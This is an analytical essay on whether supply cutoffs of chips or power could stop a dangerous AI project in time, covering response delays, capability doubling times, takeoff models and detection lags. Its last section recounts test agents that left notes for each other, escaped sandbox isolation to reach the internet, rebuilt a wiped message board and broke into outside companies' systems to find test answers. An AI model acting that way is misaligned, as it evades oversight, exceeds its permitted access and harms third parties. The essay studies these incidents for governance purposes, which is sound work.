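# Can a Supply Cutoff Take Effect Before an AI Project Outgrows It?

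## What does it mean for a supply cutoff to arrive in time?

A supply cutoff is a deliberate stop to deliveries of chips, parts, fuel or electricity to an artificial intelligence (AI) project. The idea comes from compute governance, a branch of AI policy in which governments use their control over computing hardware to influence who builds advanced AI and how quickly. Most work in the field concerns routine rules such as export licenses and reporting duties. A cutoff is an emergency measure for when a company or state builds AI that the rest of the world judges dangerous, perhaps because its makers may lose control of it or because it would give them unchecked power. While the project still depends on goods it cannot make itself, the suppliers could refuse to deliver them.

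Outsiders need time to arrange a supply cutoff, and more time passes before it affects the project, which keeps improving throughout. The proposal therefore depends on whether the cutoff can take effect before the project outgrows it.

### What the project buys

A frontier AI project, meaning one that trains the most capable models of its day, mainly buys accelerator chips, which are processors specialized for the matrix arithmetic behind neural networks and come with fast high-bandwidth memory. It also needs spare parts for machines that fail, electricity, and fuel for any on-site generators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. At that rate, a million such chips would need about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of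 a large nuclear reactor.

The case for outside leverage starts with how chips differ from data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm almost for free, but a chip sits in one place and does one user's work at a time. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good point of control for governments because outsiders can detect large installations, exclude people from using them, and count the chips, and because very few firms supply them. When they wrote, Nvidia designed over 90 percent of data-center graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricated the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a project that lost access could not quickly rebuild the supply chain.

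The shares date from early 2024, but little had changed by late 2025, when *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) still described Nvidia as the designer of the vast majority of AI chips, with an emerging Chinese supply chain as the main caveat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes about the strongest version of the leverage claim, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium.

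Whoever has physical possession of the chips can disconnect them from the network or the power supply, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A cloud company can therefore cut off a project that rents its chips. If a project owns its data centers, the grid operator or the government where they are located can cut it off, but foreign suppliers can only refuse to send more chips.

### The four delays

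A cutoff *binds* when it measurably slows or stops the project, which may be long after the announcement. Four delays separate the dangerous development from the moment the cutoff binds.

| Delay | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | the dangerous development happens | someone able to act knows of it |
| Decision delay | that person or body knows | an authoritative order goes out |
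| Coordination delay | the first order goes out | enough suppliers and states obey it |
| Run-down time | enough suppliers have stopped | the project exhausts its stocks, deliveries in transit and substitutes |

Their sum is the total response delay, L. The *response window*, W, is the time left, counted from the same dangerous development, before a cutoff would no longer stop the project or restore the balance between it and everyone else. A cutoff arrives in time only if

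detection delay + decision delay + coordination delay + run-down time < response window

or, writing t₁ to t₄ for the four delays in that order, L = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < W.

In a hypothetical case, a project automates most of its own research on January 1. A foreign government learns of this on March 1 and orders its chip firms to stop deliveries on April 1. The other supplier states join the cutoff by August 1. The project keeps running on chips from its warehouse, shipments already at sea and purchases through third parties until the following January 1. The cutoff therefore takes effect 2 + 1 + 4 + 5 = 12 months after the project automated its research, though the order went out after only three.

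Adding up the durations of the steps slightly overestimates L, because the steps can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about a similar chain (detect, understand, decide, intervene) in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, noting that an automated limit can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the problem. A government could likewise sound out foreign suppliers while its own ministers are still arguing. Overlap helps little if the chain starts too late, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that delayed detection can leave an otherwise effective mechanism unused. Their analysis is conceptual and contains no measured durations.

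W is harder to pin down than L. The window closes when the project no longer needs what the suppliers withhold, can make it at home, or has already done something that a shutdown would not reverse. It can also shrink without any visible change. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of an agreed pause in AI development between two rival powers, uses "response window" for a related quantity: the time a follower needs to catch up with the leader, minus the time it takes to put a response into effect. The model covers states responding to each other's secret advances, not suppliers, and its inputs are illustrative, but the same mechanism applies here. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later, only because compute keeps growing. A project with more chips in place can make the same progress faster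 once it decides to race ahead.

### Turning delay into growth

To compare a delay with AI progress one needs a *doubling time*, d: the time in which a stated measure of AI capability or input doubles. A delay of L then allows growth by a factor of

2^(L/d).

Over the 12-month chain, a measure that doubles every 4 months doubles three times, so the project is eight times larger on that measure when the shortage reaches it than when it caused the alarm. With a 2-month doubling time, it would be 64 times larger. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, and so does doubling the delay. At a 4-month doubling time, each month cut from any of the four delays leaves the project about 16 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

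We can also solve the formula for the window. If a cutoff still works as long as the project has grown by no more than a factor of F, the window is d × log₂F. With F = 4 and d = 4 months, the window is 8 months, so the 12-month chain takes four months too long.

Each measure has its own doubling time, and these can differ a lot even within one model. Gan assumes that compute doubles every 6 months, but that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. A year's delay then means four times the compute and twice the research pace, and neither figure directly measures how dangerous the project has become. The formula also assumes that the doubling time d is constant. If AI speeds up its own development, d shortens during the delay and the project grows more than the formula predicts.

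The delays probably won't shorten to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that when technology accelerates, people do not think or confer any faster, and many institutions still run on rigid schedules. It offers a thought experiment in which the century from 1925 to 2025 brings the same technological change, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Detection, decision and coordination would suffer in that world because they mostly depend on people thinking and conferring. Automated triggers could take over some of this work, but people would have to agree to them beforehand.

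### Stopping the stock and stopping the flow

*Installed compute*, the chips already running in a project's data centers, is a stock, and deliveries of new chips are the flow that adds to it. Cutting the electricity shuts down all the installed chips once *backup power* (the batteries, generators or on-site plants that run a data center without the grid) runs out. An embargo on chips affects only the flow and leaves every installed chip running.

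Suppose a project's installed compute is doubling every six months when a perfect embargo stops new deliveries. A year later, the project has only a quarter of the chips it had planned on, but it still has everything it owned on the day of the embargo. Its managers can also shift those chips toward *R&D compute*, the part of installed compute used for experiments, automated researchers and training. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed spends half its compute on capability research, so it could nearly double that share by dropping its customers. After that, the project can still gain from *software-driven acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds itself up through better algorithms, without extra chips. Whether a flow cutoff can work at all depends largely on how strong this effect is.

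The argument for cutting off chip supplies is persuasive for a contest that lasts several years but weaker for a crisis that lasts months. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile, and a company that cannot buy each new generation drops out of competition at the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a stockpile shrinks unless it is replenished. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts export controls among the few tools that can stop a dangerous accumulation before it happens, because they work at the border. Over a few months, however, the chips a company already owns barely age, and it does not have time to fall a generation behind.

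An embargo also may not take effect when the government announces it. The United States introduced controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 to slow Chinese progress in AI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), officials closed loopholes in October 2023 and again in December 2024, 26 months after the first order, and added the AI Diffusion Framework in early 2025 to counter smuggling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why such gaps keep opening. The controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries, and keep banned buyers from renting the same computing power in the cloud or pooling weaker chips, but they don't provide the means to do any of this. The episode is an imperfect guide to an emergency, because Washington meant to slow a whole country over years and had time to fix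 the rules as it went, but it does show that an order can come years before its effect.

### Stopping, slowing and failing

A cutoff can stop a project, slow it, or fail, so reading the timing condition as pass or fail is too crude. If a cutoff stretches the project's doubling time from 4 months to 8, the project grows by a factor of 2.8 over the following year instead of 8. It has not stopped, but W is longer, which gives governments more time to try other measures, such as negotiation or a later attempt to cut off the power supply.

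If a cutoff is meant to restore the balance between a project and its rivals, it must last long enough for the rivals to catch up. Even if the project stops completely, that can take longer than the size of its lead suggests. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has halted completely, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas leaking from the leader, and this leakage shrinks as the gap closes. If the leader only slowed down, the follower would need longer to catch up and might never do so.

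A failed cutoff may leave the outsiders worse off than before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favors controls but acknowledges that they give the target reasons to smuggle, to find algorithms that need less compute, and to build its own chip industry. Each of these responses lengthens the run-down time in the next attempt.

### Where the timing question comes from

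The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to shape the current worry that there might be no time to respond. Bostrom described three possible speeds for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to something radically smarter, now known as *takeoff*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, says that the speed of takeoff affects which responses are feasible.

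A chain of delays that includes a human decision can't finish within minutes, but even a very slow chain would have time to finish over decades. The lengths of the four delays therefore matter in the moderate range, where they determine whether a cutoff arrives in time.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. He modeled the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as "optimization power", the effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", how hard it is to turn that effort into further improvement. He expected effort to rise as human-level AI attracts money and attention, and to rise faster still after "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall or hold steady as AI reached human level. The reading-group summary calls this unconvincing, because more effort going into a project is common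 and does not show that the project is close to supplying most of its own inputs. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, and the writer Kevin Kelly expected faster thinking to be held back by slower processes that it could not speed up.

Building hardware is an obvious candidate for such a slow process. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes over AI risk, reports the optimists' argument that self-improving AI would need huge specialized computing facilities that take years to build, which leaves society time to observe, debate and respond. A chip embargo rests on roughly the same premise. Strong software-driven acceleration would undercut both the optimists' argument and the case for an embargo.

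Later writers have moved the boundaries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a piece for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count a takeoff lasting months, weeks or days as fast and one lasting years or decades as slow. Their division suits supply cutoffs better than Bostrom's, because a cutoff's chain of delays is probably workable if takeoff lasts years but not if it lasts months. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff by its economic effects, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubles over one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, note that the two kinds of definition can give different results if capabilities advance rapidly inside a laboratory before any product reaches the market. They therefore consider both how long a takeoff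 lasts and whether outsiders could observe it "in time to respond".

In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a cutoff involves 12 months of delays, it takes effect six months before takeoff ends if the process starts on the first day, and just as takeoff ends if it starts six months late. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, so an outside government that finds out only at the halfway mark has about three months for its decision, its diplomacy and the target's run-down combined. Gan took the 18 months as an illustrative input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also ran the main results with a takeoff twice as long.

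## How fast are AI capabilities doubling, and how much faster could they go?

The growth formula depends on the doubling time d. Over a 12-month delay, a measure that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold, while one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold. Researchers have published doubling times near both ends of that range, sometimes for the same measure.

### Task length

The most quoted measure is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, pays skilled professionals to do them, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

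A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so it doesn't apply to every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

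In January 2026, METR (2026) published a second version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time depends on the suite and on where the trend line starts:

| Trend fitted to models since | Old suite | New suite | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

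The trends are steeper on the new suite mostly because the tasks changed. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35 and 57 percent lower on the new tasks than on the old ones, and GPT-5 scored 55 percent higher. METR gave a confidence interval for the 131-day figure (107 to 161 days) but none for the 89-day one, which also rests on the fewest models. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modeling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, or about a month of progress at the 89-day rate. Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results, lists METR's fitted doubling times, using data to April 2026, as 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023.

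By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update as evidence on how far AI can speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can do doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

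That is about 110 days, longer than January's 89 days but shorter than the 131-day figure. The two suites differ too much to conclude that progress has slowed since January, but the newer figure gives no evidence that the doubling time of the public models' horizon is still shrinking. Four months is a reasonable round estimate of the current doubling time.

### Other yardsticks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of hacking tasks in much the same way. In a December 2025 trends report, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. The models it tested in 2026 exceeded that trend.

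Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The index rises roughly linearly. Epoch puts the slope at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

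The ECI rises in a straight line, so it has no doubling time, and a model scoring 160 can't be called twice as capable as one scoring 80. The index can still be used to check METR's figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam passes on a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months if the ECI rises 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4. The check isn't fully independent, because the rule comes from the models in METR's own sample.

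Compute grows a little more slowly. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months from 2019 to 2025. A company can grow its largest training run faster than its largest site by training for longer or across several sites. Compute is the only one of these measures that a chip embargo affects directly.

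### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is seldom true of real research. The November update included some work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

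The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

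Two success rates for each month are enough to draw a rough version of METR's curve. If the two groups of tasks average about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, OpenAI's 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend. But the same curves put the 80 percent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, and at that pace it would take a year and a half to double. The 80 percent result is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks ten times shorter than the ones it was fitted to. If it holds, the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

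Naam also estimates real-world 80 percent horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about nine minutes for Google. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant 33-fold gap wouldn't matter much here, since it is about five doublings, and real work would trail the benchmarks by some 20 months if horizons doubled every four months. Naam's case therefore depends on how fast real-world horizons grow. He finds that from June to October OpenAI's real-world 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than expected from either METR's trend or the fast scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025.

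That is a short period, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give agents as the models improved. The choice of 80 percent also matters, because an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful to a team that can test its output automatically and try again, but nearly useless otherwise. Much of AI research falls between these cases, so a doubling time of four or five months is plausible for the parts that are easy to check, and Naam's slower rate is plausible for the rest.

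### Why a doubled time horizon is not a doubled ability to escape a cutoff

Doubling a model's time horizon from 8 to 16 hours might bring a project no closer to doing without its suppliers, or it might let the project remove the last human from its research loop, after which progress would speed up. Time horizons can be used to rank models and estimate roughly how many doublings separate them, but they don't measure how much each doubling would help a project under embargo.

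METR's suite also covers hardly any of the work that a project cut off from chips would need to do, such as making chips, finding smugglers, or repairing machines without spare parts. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) noted that when it applied its method to other fields, the horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for computer work that depends on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. If horizons for visual tasks also double every four months, they are about two years behind those for software.

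The time horizon also doesn't measure how much work a project can do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A project with a fixed stock of chips could double the number of agents it runs by cutting the compute each one uses. Its time horizon wouldn't change, but the extra agents might help it more than a longer time horizon would.

An eightfold increase in the time horizon during a 12-month response is therefore best read as three more doublings like those since 2024. Whether that is too many depends on how close the project already was to automating its own research.

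### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the best evidence, which comes from METR's visit to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

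Speeding up progress by a factor of 1.9 would shorten a four-month doubling time to about two months, and a factor of 1.4 would shorten it to just under three. The effect appears mainly in models the public can't use, so an outside government that tracks only released models would overestimate the doubling time.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may overstate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months,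 though it had changed its mind about this several times and has little confidence in the conclusion.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that the redacted details would have given others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). There are also rival explanations for the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it, and he thinks part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier.

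Employees' own estimates run much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Suppose, though, that they are right for part of the work and that the rest goes no faster than before. If s is the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, the whole moves

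1 / (s + (1 − s)/12)

times as fast. Setting this equal to 2 gives s ≈ 0.45. In that case even infinitely fast agents would raise the pace only to 2.2 times the old one, until AI took over some of the remaining 45 percent. What is left probably includes waiting for experiments to run and deciding which ones to run. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers, for example, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

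In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi extrapolates METR's result and finds that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors with no human help, may be less than a year away. He calls the extrapolation naive and lists ways it could fail, including bottlenecks that haven't appeared yet. The extrapolation also requires the remaining human share of the work to shrink on schedule, which METR's estimate of past speed doesn't establish.

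### Forecasts of takeoff length

In his 2023 Open Philanthropy report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson modeled the growth of *effective compute*, the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the world's cognitive tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute rise faster. Davidson counted takeoff from the point where AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. He gave even odds that this would take less than three years, a one in four chance of less than a year, and a one in ten chance of less than three months. The length of takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20 percent of them, which nobody has measured.

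Davidson later moved to Forethought, the research group that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and studied software-driven acceleration. The crucial number is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Let A be the level of software and S the accumulated effort, so that A = Sʳ in suitable units. Suppose AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, better software means proportionally more AI labor, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

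dS/dt = Sʳ

Each doubling of A multiplies S by 2^(1/r), and it takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the doubling before it. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and progress speeds up without any new chips. With r = 0.8, each takes 19 percent more time, and the loop dies down. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

In a 2025 paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and limited how far software could improve in total. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the first year of fully automated AI research would bring more than three years' worth of progress, and about a 20 percent chance that it would bring more than ten. Because r could be above or below 1, the model allows either an explosion or a fizzle, and the data on past algorithmic progress can't yet rule out either.

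The equation dS/dt = Sʳ is the weakest step in the argument because research also needs experiments, which run on the same chips as the agents. If chips limit research more than the supply of capable agents does, doubling the number of agents less than doubles the effective effort, and the loop may stop sustaining itself even if r is above 1. A later section considers how much this would weaken a project cut off from new chips.

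The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes its own feedback assumptions and uses Gan's model for its 18-month example. In that model, research at the end of takeoff is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute, because the AI doing it is better. Compute growth over the 18 months speeds up research by another factor of 2.8, so progress at the end is 28 times as fast as on the first day. Without these two effects, the same progress would take almost seven years. The 18-month figure therefore depends mostly on the tenfold speedup, which Gan assumed rather than estimated.

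METR found that a steady exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concedes that the hyperbolic claim isn't yet well supported on METR's measure, but argues that a hyperbola fits better if one compares models with people at human levels of reliability. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues warn that no independent body has validated the influential takeoff models, and recommend the kind of adversarial testing that climate models get. They also propose dropping long-timeline assumptions once AI completes multiweek software projects on its own. On the November trend, AI is one doubling away from completing two-week benchmark tasks, though real projects are messier.

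### Experiments that intelligence can't hurry

Physical experiments, like the construction of computing facilities, could set a floor under the length of takeoff. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the argument a mathematical form. A researcher, human or machine, faces a pool of ideas of which a fraction p would work. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a good idea is then

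β + (1 − β)p

More intelligence raises β but doesn't shorten the tests. If one idea in ten is good, a researcher with β = 0.9 finds the next good one 4.8 times as fast as a researcher with β = 0.1. As good ideas become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of 9 times, the ratio of the two β values.

Luuk then simulated searches in which a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even a searcher that chose tests perfectly needed 902 time units in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. The result depends on assuming that intelligence only helps choose among tests. A smarter system might also design quicker tests, run many at once or replace some with simulation, which the model leaves out.

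Luuk agrees that the floor is much weaker in purely digital fields, and most AI research is digital. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect slower software-driven acceleration inside a data center. It applies much better to what a project under embargo would have to do next, such as building a chip industry, where each attempt at a manufacturing process takes time in a physical factory. A project might plausibly surpass human researchers in software within months and still need years to replace its suppliers.

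### Three growth cases

The evidence doesn't establish a single doubling time, so the later calculations use three cases. The slow case uses METR's long-run figure of about seven months, which also allows for AI improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. The current-pace case assumes a steady four months. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, which corresponds to r of about 1.2.

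With a first doubling time d and a ratio q between one doubling and the next, n doublings take

T = d(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

With d = 4 months and q = 0.9, the doubling time falls to 2.8 months after a year, and T stays below 40 months however large n becomes. No real project could double endlessly within 40 months, so the accelerating case is meant only for about the first two years. Its acceleration is also milder than METR's central estimate for Anthropic. If the pace doubled in a year, each doubling would be about 17 percent shorter than the last, and growth over that year would be 14-fold instead of 10-fold.

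| Case | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 months throughout | 1.8× | 3.3× | 11× |
| Current pace | 4 months throughout | 2.8× | 8× | 64× |
| Accelerating | 4 months at first, each doubling 10 percent shorter | 2.9× | 10× | about 400× |

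## How long does it take to notice that a cutoff is needed?

The detection delay ends when someone able to order or join a cutoff learns of the danger. That is usually a government or a supplier outside the project. First, an employee or an automated monitor must notice something odd, a manager must understand what it means, and the company must tell the outsider, who then decides whether to believe it. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published dated accounts of AI agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests. These accounts give a first idea of how long the process takes.

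### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's case began two months before it affected any other company. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) starts the timeline on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the isolated test machines could reach. On May 26, an agent tricked the store into contacting the internet, which the test setup should have prevented. One team noticed both behaviors in late May, but the leaders who later dealt with the problem did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

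On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. The security team removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had a new board and internet access.

On July 11, they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, mentions a report to law enforcement but says the company did not know which model had attacked it, or whether it was a hosted commercial model or one anyone can download.

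According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI stopped the tests because of a security alert about unusual use of Artifactory accounts. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and exchanged information with Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

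That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest run dated from April. A setup error had left the test machines connected to the internet while the instructions told the models they were offline.

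| Incident | Began | Understood | Affected party told | Public told | First restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, from the victim's side | July 11 | by July 13, but not who was behind it | – | July 16 | July 13 |
| Hugging Face break-in, from OpenAI's side | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | July 19 |
| Unauthorized internet access at OpenAI | May 26 | July 19–20 | – | July 21 | July 5, partial |
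| Anthropic's test breaches | from April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | July 23 |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within two days, but OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible. Counting from May 26, when the agents first reached the internet, OpenAI took 55 days. A foreign government able to stop chip deliveries to OpenAI could not have learned from Hugging Face whom to cut off, so its own delay would have been at least ten days.

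Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April the first one happened. Once the search began on July 23, it took only two days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before the search, staff watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterward. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

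An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal may have taken longer to reach a government. It reportedly happened on June 18, came to light in August and reached the Australian government on September 10. If so, at least six weeks passed before anyone noticed it, and at least ten more days passed before officials heard. These dates are less well documented than those in the table, so the estimate at the end of this section does not depend on them.

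Better monitoring could shorten these delays a lot. OpenAI found that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. However, OpenAI tested the system on an incident its engineers had already studied, and it may do worse on new kinds of misbehavior. Alarms also help only if people believe them, and Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

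### Why a break-in is easier to notice than a research breakthrough

Most of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, according to Fortune (2026), and each failure could leave a trace in someone's logs. The intrusion also had a clear starting date and a victim with its own security staff. A project whose AI is getting better at AI research has none of these, and it can double its pace without touching anyone else's computers.

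The few known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only incidents that someone found. Anthropic might not have looked for its breaches until months later if OpenAI had kept quiet. If other incidents are still hidden, the true average delay is longer than the table indicates.

One case does involve a rise in research speed, which METR traced back to October 2025 at Anthropic. Outsiders had earlier hints from released models, which reflected part of the gain, but they got an independent measurement only about a year after the speed-up began.

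Part of that year was unavoidable, because even with complete data, a faster trend takes time to stand out from ordinary variation between models. If the Epoch Capabilities Index suddenly began rising at twice its usual 14 points a year, the leading model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. That is less than the four-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so an analyst could easily mistake it for one unusually good model. After six months the difference would be seven points and much harder to attribute to one such model. A statistical test of research speed therefore probably takes three to six months to detect a change, although direct evidence, such as a lab's records of which experiments its agents ran without help, could reveal it sooner.

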